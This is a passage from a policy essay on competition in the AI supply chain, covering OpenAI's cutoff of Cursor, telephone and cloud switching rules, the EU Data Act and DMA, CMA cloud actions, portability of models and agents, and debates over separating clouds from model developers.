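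The violation Musk admitted was using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's Grok model, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). This technique, called distillation, can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It threatens OpenAI commercially, and it can also create a safety problem if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. Nobody has accused Cursor itself of misuse, and the cutoff helps OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. Developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, which restricts access less than a complete ban and makes misuse easier to trace.

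Anthropic continued to supply Cursor, although it had cut off Windsurf over a similar purchase. IDC suggests that Anthropic valued its access to SpaceX's computing. If so, ownership by a competitor did not always lead to refusal in 2026, and a bargain between large companies decided which startup kept its supplier. Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, so the harm to it was limited. European law offered Cursor's customers little help, because the EU's cloud switching rules protect customers who leave a supplier but do not cover those whose supplier cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

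A rule can separate most of these cases by what the refusal depends on. A safety reason should follow from what the model can do and how the customer is likely to use it, so it should apply equally to the developer's investors and partners. If Anthropic had said that coding agents made Claude 3 too dangerous, its continued sales to Cursor would have disproved that claim. The developer should also have to choose a restriction that fits the risk. Blocking requests to write malicious code, if it works, is easier to justify on safety grounds than refusing to serve a whole company.

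The FCC's former net neutrality rules allowed internet providers to slow traffic only when the main reason was technical, not commercial, and the measure fitted that purpose. A federal appeals court struck the rules down in January 2025 because the FCC lacked authority over broadband, not because it found this test unworkable. Congress could use the wording to write a similar test for AI safety. European law already lets a dominant company refuse access that would endanger a platform's security, but the company has to prove the danger. The European Commission's rejection of Meta's technical arguments shows that a regulator can examine such a claim.

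AI developers will sometimes have weaker evidence against a customer than a telephone or messaging company would, because the harm they fear has not happened yet. Heavy penalties for mistaken refusals could therefore be dangerous. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance that a customer will use a model to cause $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. If refusing carries a 20% chance of losing a discrimination case that costs $100 million, the expected cost of refusing is $20 million. The developer would expect to lose less money by serving the customer, even if it had to pay for all the damage.

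One solution is to exempt a developer from damages if it followed criteria it had filed with a regulator beforehand. It would still have to restore service if its refusal turned out to be wrong. The criteria could stay confidential where publishing them would help attackers, and the regulator could compare them with the list of customers who received the model. During the review, customers whose access the developer wanted to end could keep the models they already used, unless the developer showed an immediate danger. Under such a rule, Windsurf would have kept Claude 3 and Anthropic could still have held back Mythos.

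## Switching and interoperability rules, from telephones to cloud computing

A duty to supply protects customers who want to keep their supplier, while interoperability rules help those who want to leave or combine suppliers. American telephone regulators imposed two interoperability rules that worked, one for equipment and one for phone numbers. European regulators are now trying similar rules for cloud services and phones.

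### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device called the Carterfone that let someone with a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, and the device passed sound between the two without an electrical connection to the telephone network. AT&T banned it because AT&T's terms forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied. In 1968 the FCC struck down that ban and allowed any device that did not harm the network.

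AT&T then required customers to connect other companies' equipment through a protective device rented from the telephone company, which made competing products more expensive to use. In 1975 the FCC adopted public technical standards instead. A manufacturer could register a product that met them, and customers could plug it into a standard jack. Telephone companies challenged the program in court and lost, and it took full effect in 1977. Customers could later attach a modem to their line without asking permission.

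The right to connect was of little use for nine years because AT&T still set the conditions. The right also covered only equipment that customers bought themselves, not equipment that the Bell companies bought from Western Electric.

### Keeping the number

American businesses print toll-free numbers in their advertisements, so changing one is expensive. Until May 1993, the digits after "800" identified the carrier, so a business that changed carriers had to change its number. The FCC then made the numbers portable. The network began looking up each number's carrier in a central database, and a business could keep its number when it switched to MCI or Sprint.

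In theory, easier switching can raise or lower prices. A company that charges everyone the same price wants to charge more to customers who can't easily leave, but it also wants to charge less to attract new ones it can keep for years. Portability weakens both motives. The economist Brian Viard tested which had been stronger by comparing AT&T's contracts for private corporate networks that included toll-free service with those that didn't. After portability, AT&T's margins on the contracts with toll-free service fell relative to the others. A general fall in the cost of long-distance calls can't easily explain the difference, because it would have affected both kinds of contract.

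Viard's study covers only one carrier and measures prices rather than how many customers left. A later study by Minjung Park found a similar pattern for American mobile phones, whose numbers became portable in November 2003. Prices fell by about 7% on plans with the most minutes and 1% on those with the fewest, although mobile service was getting cheaper for other reasons too.

AT&T had apparently gained more from exploiting its existing toll-free customers than from attracting new ones, even though the market was growing quickly in 1993 and new customers should have been especially valuable. The cloud market looks similar. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* found that providers compete mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time. Easier switching would probably lower cloud prices as well. The comparison is imperfect because large cloud customers negotiate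 their own prices, and a provider can offer a newcomer a discount without cutting anyone else's bill.

### Why so few customers leave a cloud

Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change providers each year, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) report *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). A low rate doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay. But the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

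The most visible obstacle to switching cloud providers is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. These fees most affect small customers and those that store a lot of data. Proprietary services are usually a larger obstacle. If a customer has written a program for a database that only Amazon offers, it has to rewrite part of the program to run it on Microsoft's cloud, and the staff who maintain it have to learn a new system. One financial institution told the CMA that a move would take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees. A large supermarket said that even its simplest programs would take more than a month each to move.

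Suppose a company that wants to switch cloud providers has to move one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. At 5 cents a gigabyte, the egress fee is $50,000, and its engineers' time costs another $550,000. If the company plans three years ahead, its current provider can charge up to $200,000 a year more than a rival before switching would save money. Abolishing the egress fee would lower that figure to about $183,000. Halving the engineering work would lower it to about $108,000, even if the fee remained.

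Many customers also have discounts for committed spending, which they may lose if they move work elsewhere. The CMA concluded that competitors could profitably match these discounts and that the discounts did not harm competition in their current form.

The CMA did find harm in how Microsoft licenses its software. Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. A British company that depends on that software may therefore find a rival cloud more expensive, even if it can easily move its data. The CMA considered this partial foreclosure, even though Amazon and Google are two of the largest companies in the world.

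### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act came into force in January 2024 and has applied in full since September 12, 2025. It allows cloud providers to require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may ask for longer.

The Act phases out switching charges. Since January 11, 2024, providers have been allowed to charge no more than the switch costs them, and from January 12, 2027, they may charge nothing. They may still charge a customer who uses two clouds at once for moving data between them, but only at cost. Early termination penalties do not count as switching charges, so a customer with a large spending commitment may still have to pay to leave.

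The technical duties vary with the service. A company that rents out basic servers and storage must take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results on the new cloud. Providers of more specialized services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. These duties remove only part of the engineering work, because exporting a database is much easier than rewriting the programs that use it.

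The Data Act changed prices early and far beyond Europe. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all announced free transfers for departing customers worldwide between January and March 2024, almost three years before the deadline. Microsoft said it was responding to the law, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*, which examined the three programs. But customers had to apply in advance and normally finish their transfers within 60 days. Microsoft covered only customers who left its cloud entirely, and it refunded them after they had canceled every subscription. Civo, a small British provider with far fewer customers than the hyperscalers, abolished all its egress fees that April.

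### Amazon and Microsoft become gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU and its owner is large enough. Cloud services had not qualified because their providers sell mostly to businesses, whose individual users are hard to count. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations to decide whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should qualify anyway.

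On December 8, 2026, the European Commission brought AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that they are the EU's two largest clouds and have led the market for nearly two decades, that their proprietary features make leaving difficult, and that their investments in AI reinforce their position. Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply and could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. The decision does not cover Google Cloud, whose global market share is 14%, compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure.

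Kirkwood (2026) writes in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that two of the DMA's duties fit clouds fairly well. Gatekeepers must provide continuous, real-time access to users' data so that it can be moved elsewhere, and they may not restrict customers from switching between the software services they reach through the platform. The second duty might stop Amazon from making another developer's model harder to use on AWS than its own Nova. Few of the other duties suit a cloud, and a separate investigation into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the cloud is still open. The duty to give businesses access on fair terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so it gives AI developers no right to computing.

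### Britain asks for voluntary steps

The CMA's inquiry had recommended that its board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let the CMA write binding rules for them. In March 2026 the board chose a quicker route and welcomed voluntary steps by both companies, listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026). Both agreed to give departing British customers at least 180 days of free transfers, even if they were leaving only one service, and to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses at the same time. They also promised direct connections between their data centers and those of their largest competitors.

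The companies' commitments to the CMA are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press wrote, but both companies agreed to write the new fee rules into customers' contracts, which customers could enforce in court. Customers have no such contractual right to the direct connections. The 180 days would still be too short for the financial institution that expected to need a year.

By October, AWS and Microsoft had both dropped their exit fees and connected data centers with at least one rival, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026). The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move running systems between them. In November it asked developers for evidence on both, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and could still open a formal cloud investigation.

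Microsoft's licensing was the main gap. The CMA had seen no material progress on it by March, so in May it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed giving that business strategic market status. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling. The CMA also wants to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says its products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable.

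The technology trade association CCIA (2026) welcomed the voluntary approach and said that broader rules would have impeded investment in cloud services, but it wanted action on software licensing. Its members include Amazon and Google, which would gain from both positions. The investment argument is also hard to apply to egress fees, since the hyperscalers dropped many of them years before they had to and have kept spending heavily on data centers.

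### Do customers switch more?

There is little sign yet that they do. The CMA said in March 2026 that the effect of the voluntary steps on customers' choice "remains to be seen". According to Stanciuc, its October update lists what the companies have done but not how many customers moved.

The best earlier evidence comes from Amazon, which told the CMA in 2025 that requests for free transfers had stayed fairly stable since it launched its program in March 2024. The CMA considered the number low for a company with so many customers. If fees had been the main obstacle, requests should have risen as customers learned of the program. Amazon turned down requests from companies that had already begun to move, so some customers apparently learned of it too late. The longer deadlines and the option to leave one service at a time may help more, but customers have had them for less than a year.

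Switching rules can also benefit customers who stay, because a credible threat to leave may get them a better price. Regulators should therefore look at what comparable customers pay as well as how many switch.

### Changing models and moving agents

An application that only sends text to a model is easy to move. Its requests contain the model's name, some instructions and the user's text, and the answer comes back in a fixed layout. Many developers and clouds accept the layout that OpenAI made popular, so switching models may require changing little more than a web address, a password and the model's name. Amazon (2026) sells a gateway that sends an application's requests to models from different developers. The customer still has to test the new model, because the same instructions can produce different results.

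Other parts of an AI system depend much more on the supplier.

| What the customer has | What it can take along | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in a common format | Nearly everything | Testing and some instructions |
| A fine-tuned closed model | The training examples | The fine-tuning, on another model |
| A fine-tuned open model | The examples and, where the supplier permits, the weights | Setup on the new machines |
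| Documents prepared for AI search | The documents | The search index, if the new system uses a different indexing model |
| An agent's tools | Connections that follow an open standard | Logins, permissions and testing |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's examples. If the model is closed, its developer keeps the resulting weights, so the customer cannot run them anywhere else. AI search has a similar problem because a model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another model cannot use those lists because it encodes meaning differently. A customer that switches models keeps its documents but has to pay to process all of them again.

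Agents are the hardest to move. A retailer's agent might handle refunds by reading orders from a database, checking them against the store's policy and issuing payments. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that both Amazon and Microsoft support, gives the agent a common way to use these tools. But it doesn't transfer the agent's permission to issue payments, the limit on payment size or the records of earlier cases. For this retailer, the CMA's work on logins may matter more than its work on egress fees.

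AI may also make switching cheaper. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of changing clouds, at least somewhat. In the earlier example, engineering made up more than 90% of the cost of moving, so good agents could lower that cost by more than the ban on fees does. They would not reduce Microsoft's licensing prices or penalties for leaving a contract early, so those terms are a better target for regulators.

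### Rival assistants on Android

Most people carry only one phone, so an assistant that cannot work properly on it cannot reach them through another. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, therefore argues that rival AI services need the same access to a phone's operating system as the company that owns the system. Google controls Android and also makes Gemini, so it has a reason to keep the best features for its own assistant.

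The DMA already required Google to give other developers free and effective access to Android's features. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what that meant for AI, and on July 16 it adopted binding measures for 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The features include starting an assistant by voice, letting it use information about what is happening on the phone, and letting it act inside other apps. Google has to make most of the changes in Android 18 by August 1, 2027, BTW Media reported. Under a second decision, competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web, get anonymized data from Google Search.

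The final measures are more flexible than the Commission's April draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that five features are now restricted to assistants that pass a certification process, which Google will run. Some vetting is reasonable, since an assistant that can see the screen and operate other apps could steal passwords or spend money. But AT&T also had a plausible safety argument when it made customers rent its protective device. The FCC solved that problem by publishing the standards and registering products itself. The Commission could similarly have an independent body certify assistants and require Gemini to take the same tests.

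### Scarce chips and large rivals

Switching rules don't increase the supply of chips. If every cloud provider has already committed its newest chips to other customers, a developer can't get them by switching, even if switching is free. If another provider does have chips available, the developer may still have to adapt its programs to run on them.

Easier switching may mostly move customers among the three hyperscalers. Amazon and Microsoft began by connecting their data centers to Google's and each other's, and Amazon has since added Oracle, another large company. Smaller clouds mostly have to ask for a connection. They still face the barriers that the CMA found in basic cloud services. A new company has to spend heavily on data centers it can't easily resell, and its larger competitors have lower average costs.

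Portable toll-free numbers put pressure on AT&T because MCI and Sprint already had national networks that could carry the calls. A new cloud company would first have to build data centers and obtain chips for them.

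## What the cases share and where AI differs

The table sets out the main telephone and electricity cases.

| Case | Remedy | Bottleneck | Who paid for new investment | How the boundary held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1956 | Free patent licenses; AT&T confined to telecommunications | Bell's patents | AT&T and outside inventors | Well, until the 1984 settlement replaced it | More invention outside telephone equipment |
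| Telephone equipment, 1977, and toll-free numbers, 1993 | Interoperability | Connection to the network; the number | Competing manufacturers and carriers | Well, once the FCC wrote the technical rules | Customers could attach modems; AT&T's margins fell |
| Bell, 1984 | Ownership split and equal access | Local lines | Local companies and long-distance carriers | Until 1996, when Congress began to lift it | Equipment and long distance opened up |
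| US local lines, 1996 | Access at cost-based rents | Local lines | Incumbents, and entrants with borrowed money | Eight years of lawsuits over what to share | Most large entrants failed or sold out |
| Britain, 2006 | Functional, then legal separation | Local lines | BT and private rivals | Well, after a second reform | Fairer treatment of rivals; fiber came late, then fast |
| New Zealand, 2011 | Ownership split | Local lines | Chorus, with cheap public capital | Well | Early and nearly complete fiber |
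| Australia, 2009 | State-owned network | Local lines | Mostly the state | Well | High costs and repeated redesign |
| England and Wales, 1990 | Grid separated from power plants | The grid | Private generators | The grid stayed separate; generators bought retailers | Lower costs at once, lower prices a decade later |
| California, 1998 | Utilities sold plants and bought on spot markets | Generating capacity at peak hours | Hardly anyone before the crisis | Until the state took over buying power | Price spike, blackouts and a bankruptcy |
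| Ohio, 2000s | Separate companies under one parent | Local wires | Shareholders, who then sought subsidies | Badly | Bribery and a bailout |

### When the remedies worked

Most of the successes involved a physical network that nobody could replace for decades, which gave regulators time to make mistakes. Britain took 11 years to go from the first version of Openreach to a separate company, and the lines were still a bottleneck at the end.

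Opening a market also helped much more when capable companies were ready to enter it. MCI and Sprint had their own long-distance networks, and other manufacturers already knew how to make telephones. Most of the companies that sold local service over rented lines after 1996 had little equipment of their own, and they collapsed when credit or cheap access ran out.

Investors needed some assurance that they would get their money back. New Zealand used public capital to provide it, and Britain promised not to cap returns too soon. Long contracts gave investors much of the same assurance in New England's electricity market. California's regulators discouraged such contracts, which contributed to the state's electricity crisis of 2000–01.

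Boundaries held best where they were easy to identify, such as at a telephone jack or the edge of the high-voltage grid, and worst when they ran through the middle of a service or when one parent company owned both sides.

These are rules of thumb. Governments usually changed several things at once, and ten cases are too few to separate the effects.

### Is there a lasting bottleneck?

A closed AI model is currently a fairly weak bottleneck, because customers can instead download a model that is almost as good. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models.

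An application company that lost its supplier could therefore switch to a model roughly as good as the best closed model of three months earlier. That limits what a closed developer can charge, since its customers pay extra only for a three-month lead. The lead is worth little to a shop that uses AI to answer refund questions, but it may be worth a great deal to a coding tool like Windsurf, which lost users soon after it lost direct access to Claude.

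The three-month figure has two weaknesses. It covers only models that the public can use, and the leading developers have stronger ones in-house. It also depends on companies continuing to release their weights, which no law requires. As Xu, Wang and colleagues point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised in November 2026), Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025 but released no weights for Muse Spark, the model it introduced in 2026.

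Chinese developers now matter more in open-weight models. By August 2026, Hugging Face users had published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep releasing weights, because it charges companies to run Qwen on its cloud. If it stopped, nobody could take back the weights already published, but those weights would fall further behind newer models every month.

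Open-weight models still need computers to run them, so computing is a more likely bottleneck than the models. But unlike copper lines, AI chips have to be replaced every few years, so a newcomer with enough money can compete for the next generation without duplicating everything that came before. The obstacle is getting the chips and the power, which even Microsoft has trouble doing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

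Cloud computing therefore looks more like California's power plants on a hot afternoon than like the local telephone network. A supplier with a modest market share can have a lot of power over customers when supply is short, and much less a year later. A split would not produce more chips, but it would remove one reason for a supplier to make a particular customer wait for them.

### Who pays for data centers

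Four companies that own both data centers and AI models are doing much of the building. The table shows their capital spending forecasts for 2026, which Fitzgerald collected.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
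| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | more than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leave out some of the ways companies pay for computing. A July estimate that counts finance leases and customers' prepayments put the hyperscalers' spending for the year near $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

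Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for $585–595 billion of the October total, or about 80%. All three would have to separate their clouds from their AI businesses under the Vanderbilt blueprint. Meta would not have to, as long as its data centers served only Meta.

Fortune (2026) reported that, until recently, investors were reassured because big technology companies were paying for much of the AI boom out of their own profits. An independent AWS would keep its own large profits but could no longer draw on money from Amazon's retail business. An independent Google Cloud would lose access to money from search advertising. Each would have to rely more on lenders, who would want to see signed contracts.

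Such contracts already exist on a large scale. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion, exceed the four companies' combined capital budget for 2026, although they cover several years. An independent cloud company could borrow against commitments like these. But Anthropic can honor them only if its revenue keeps growing, and a lender will charge for that risk. An integrated owner such as Google is better protected, because it can use the machines for Gemini if an outside customer fails.

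The extra cost of borrowing might be smaller than critics of separation expect, because chips wear out or become obsolete so quickly that most of what their owner has to recover is their purchase price rather than interest. If $10 billion of chips last five years, paying for them in equal yearly installments costs $2.37 billion a year at 6% interest and $2.64 billion at 10%, an increase of 11%. For a telephone network that lasts 40 years, the same rise in the interest rate would increase the yearly cost by 54%.

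This arithmetic assumes that someone will lend at 10%. A small model developer without a long record may find no lender willing to finance its machines, though today a hyperscaler that wants a stake in the developer might finance them. Separation would probably leave the largest developers with plenty of computing but make it harder for new ones to start, unless other patient investors replaced the hyperscalers.

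The transition could be harder than the new arrangement. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion over the coming years on leases, construction, energy and equipment. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese financial news site. Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The landlords and power companies in those contracts agreed to deal with the owner of Google Search. A law that moved the contracts to a new cloud company would have to specify whether Alphabet still guaranteed them, and the Sanders bill's 90-day deadline leaves very little time to settle that.

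### Where a boundary could run

A separation law also has to place real products on one side or the other. Most AI services combine several layers.

| What the customer buys | Computing | AI model | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented AI machines | Yes | No | No |
| Access to a model through an API | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

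The boundary between rented machines and everything above them is the easiest to define. Data centers are large, expensive and visible, and it is clear whether a company rents them to others. The law would have to restrict who owns the data centers but leave developers free to sell computing as part of a product. Otherwise it would ban ordinary services such as fine-tuning. A developer that won't release its model's weights has to fine-tune the model for customers on machines it controls, so it sells computing along with the model. It can rent those machines from an independent cloud.

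A boundary between models and applications would be much harder to maintain. A coding agent consists of a model, instructions and tools, and developers increasingly train the model to use the tools. The FCC had the same difficulty separating "basic" from "enhanced" telephone services, and rewrote its first definitions after nine years. AI products change faster than that. Claude Code, now one of the main products in dispute between developers and their customers, did not exist two years ago.

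Contracts can undermine even a clear boundary. A law that only made Amazon sell its shares in OpenAI would leave in place Amazon's exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's Frontier. The railroads used long contracts in the same way after Congress told them to stop carrying their own coal. An ownership rule would therefore need a regulator to review contracts, with some of the powers that the rule's supporters hope to do without.

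### Two economic analyses of the supply chain

Xu et al. and Qian et al. use game theory to predict how AI companies would respond to new rules. Both analyses cover the relationship between a model developer and the application companies it supplies. Neither includes a separate cloud company, so they cannot show whether to split cloud companies from model developers.

Xu and colleagues consider two periods. In the first, an established developer sets its fee and decides how much to publish about its model, from documentation to the weights. An application company adapts the model to its own product and gains experience with it. In the second period, a competing developer arrives, and the application company chooses between the two. Its experience makes it easier to stay with the first developer, but some of the published material is also useful for adapting the competitor's model, which makes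 switching easier.

Suppose adapting the established developer's model costs $100 in the first year, and experience cuts this to $60 in the second. If the established developer publishes little, adapting the competitor's model costs $80, so the application company stays, ignoring fees. If the established developer publishes everything, adapting the competitor's model costs $50, so the application company switches.

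A developer that expects to keep an application company as a customer has a reason to start with a low fee, since heavy use builds the experience that ties the company to the developer. If a law requires full openness, the company will leave anyway, so the developer charges more while it can. The company then adapts the model less in the first year. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the first-year loss is larger than the later gain from easier switching. The trap arises only when experience matters enough that the developer would otherwise have chosen a low fee. Outside those conditions, the requirement does no harm and may help.

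The trap can also disappear if experience with one model carries over to another. In the example, if the $40 saving applied to both models, the competitor's model would cost only $40 even when the established developer published little. The customer would leave with or without the law, so there would be no low fee to lose. Open standards for an agent's tools may therefore make openness rules safer, because they let a company keep more of what it has learned when it switches models.

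The effects of integration also depend on how much experience saves. A developer that merges with the application company no longer charges it a fee, which removes one of the two margins in Spengler's argument, and the merged company adapts its model more thoroughly. But Xu and colleagues assume that the merged company must use its own model. If experience saves $40, adapting that model in the second year costs $60, while adapting the competitor's would cost $50. If experience saved $60, its own model would cost only $40 to adapt, so the company would lose nothing from the restriction. If experience saved only $5, adapting its own model would cost $45 more than adapting the competitor's. Xu and colleagues find that integration raises profits, consumers' gains and total welfare when learning is strong enough, and can lower all three when it is weak.

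Real integrated companies are often less restricted than the analysis assumes. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, and Amazon sells Claude alongside Nova. This assumption makes integration look worse than it is. However, the analysis also leaves out a possible harm from integration because it includes only one application company. The merged company has no competing applications to cut off, which is the form of foreclosure that worried Windsurf's customers.

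*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) considers a market with two competing application companies but only one developer. Both companies fine-tune the developer's model with their own data, on the developer's machines. They pay one fee for the fine-tuning and another for using the fine-tuned model.

In this setting, a policy that forces the two companies to compete harder on price can hurt consumers. Each company earns less from having a better product, so it spends less on fine-tuning, and customers get a cheaper but worse service. Such policies help consumers only when computing or preparing the data is expensive, plausibly because the companies then do little fine-tuning anyway, so there is less quality to lose. Public subsidies for computing help consumers only when those costs are low. Policies that make companies compete on quality, such as punishing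 false claims about what an AI product can do, always help consumers, though they shift profit from the application companies to the developer.

Because computing keeps getting cheaper, a rule on price competition might stop helping consumers, and a subsidy that is useless now might start to work. But Xu and colleagues show that a developer may respond to a subsidy by raising its fee by more than the subsidy. If the government pays $2 toward each use and the developer charges $3 more, the application company pays an extra dollar per use.

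The AI market has several close competitors, and open-weight models are not far behind, so Qian and colleagues' assumption of a single developer with no substitute describes it poorly. Their analysis is more useful as a warning about what could happen if one developer pulled well ahead. The main lesson for legislators is that a rule's effect depends on quantities they would need to measure first, such as how much experience carries over between models.

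### The defense of the partnerships

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Barnett sees the deals between cloud companies and developers as an efficient division of labor. Cloud companies are good at raising money and running data centers, and developers are good at inventing things. Working together lets developers enter the market without building data centers first. Most developers deal with more than one cloud company, which makes it hard for any one of these companies to shut out competitors.

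Barnett also argues that leaders in digital markets lose their lead quickly. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, and Microsoft Office has lost many users to Google's free alternative. He thinks regulators who act before anyone has shown harm are punishing offenses that may never happen.

Anthropic and OpenAI became serious competitors to Google with the hyperscalers' money, which is good evidence that the division of labor is real. The history of fallen leaders is less reassuring, because Apple and Google were already large when they displaced Nokia, BlackBerry and Office, and each owned several layers of its own products. Large companies can replace each other in a market that is still closed to new ones. ChatGPT's challenge to Google Search supports Barnett's argument better, though OpenAI had Microsoft's backing.

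His evidence runs to the end of 2025. Since then, Microsoft has given up its exclusive license to OpenAI's technology and Amazon has gained an exclusive right of its own, so later events fit both sides of the argument. Working with several cloud providers also protects a developer less if they all own competing models or shares in its competitors.

CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, argues in *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) that every layer is fiercely competitive and that rivals in the other layers constrain any company that leads in one. It counts at least 94 companies that have developed more than 250 large models since 2018, over half with open licenses. It warns that a blanket ban on vertical integration could stop the exchange between layers that produces much of the progress in AI.

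The number of models is weak evidence of who has customers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Menlo Ventures estimates that four developers received 96% of spending on model APIs in 2025. CCIA also expected efficient training methods, like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to lower the barriers to entry. Open-weight models have stayed close to the frontier, but the growth in capital spending since then suggests that efficiency has not made money less important. It also named Meta's Llama as an open alternative that would keep closed developers in check, but a year later Meta did not release the weights of its new model.

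CCIA prefers to act case by case, but the Windsurf dispute showed that a startup may not survive until its case is decided. CCIA's objection to blanket bans is stronger, because a ban would also break up partnerships that have helped new developers.

### What a crash would do

Much of the competition in AI depends on investors continuing to fund it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

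Spending on railroad construction peaked in the early 1870s at nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune, and then collapsed. The industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The telephone industry followed a similar course after 2000, when the incumbents ended up owning their largest competitors.

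In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) compares an AI bust to the end of the fiber boom of the late 1990s and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds might buy valuable assets cheaply. However, fiber was still useful 20 years after the crash, while a five-year-old AI chip may not be worth the electricity it consumes. Buyers would mainly get buildings and connections to the power grid, which are scarce enough to be worth having.

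Both predictions could come true because they concern different things. A bankrupt model developer would be of little use to infrastructure funds but very useful to a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler is likely to be one of the developer's main creditors, because the developer has made long commitments to buy computing from it, and creditors often end up owning a bankrupt company. American merger law is also more lenient towards the purchase of a failing company if no buyer less harmful to competition can be found. A hyperscaler could probably argue that its purchase meets this test, and it might be right.

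Open weights would reduce the damage from a crash. Princeton CITP suggests that they could be the abandoned assets that others build on afterward, as long as regulation allows it. A government under pressure to rescue the large companies could make things worse by doing so. For that reason, Matthew Sherer urges officials to prepare now to refuse in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute.

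### The request for an antitrust exemption

All of the stronger remedies give officials more to decide, and the companies they regulate will try to influence those decisions. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the hyperscalers' power with that of the railroads in the Gilded Age, when American politics was notoriously corrupt. Such influence is more likely to meet organized opposition in AI than it was in Ohio's electricity industry. Ohio's households had little chance of organizing against FirstEnergy, but a rule that favors Microsoft will usually hurt Amazon or Google, which can afford their own lobbyists. The danger is greater when the large companies want the same thing.

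Some of the proposals would add to that danger. If Congress had to approve the charter of every AI company worth $1 billion, legislators would have something very valuable to grant or withhold. If the Treasury owned half of each large AI company, as under the Sanders bill, the government would profit from weak competition. Australia's state-owned network already benefits from a levy on its competitors.

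In 2026 several AI leaders did ask for the same thing. In September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He also called for an antitrust exemption, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

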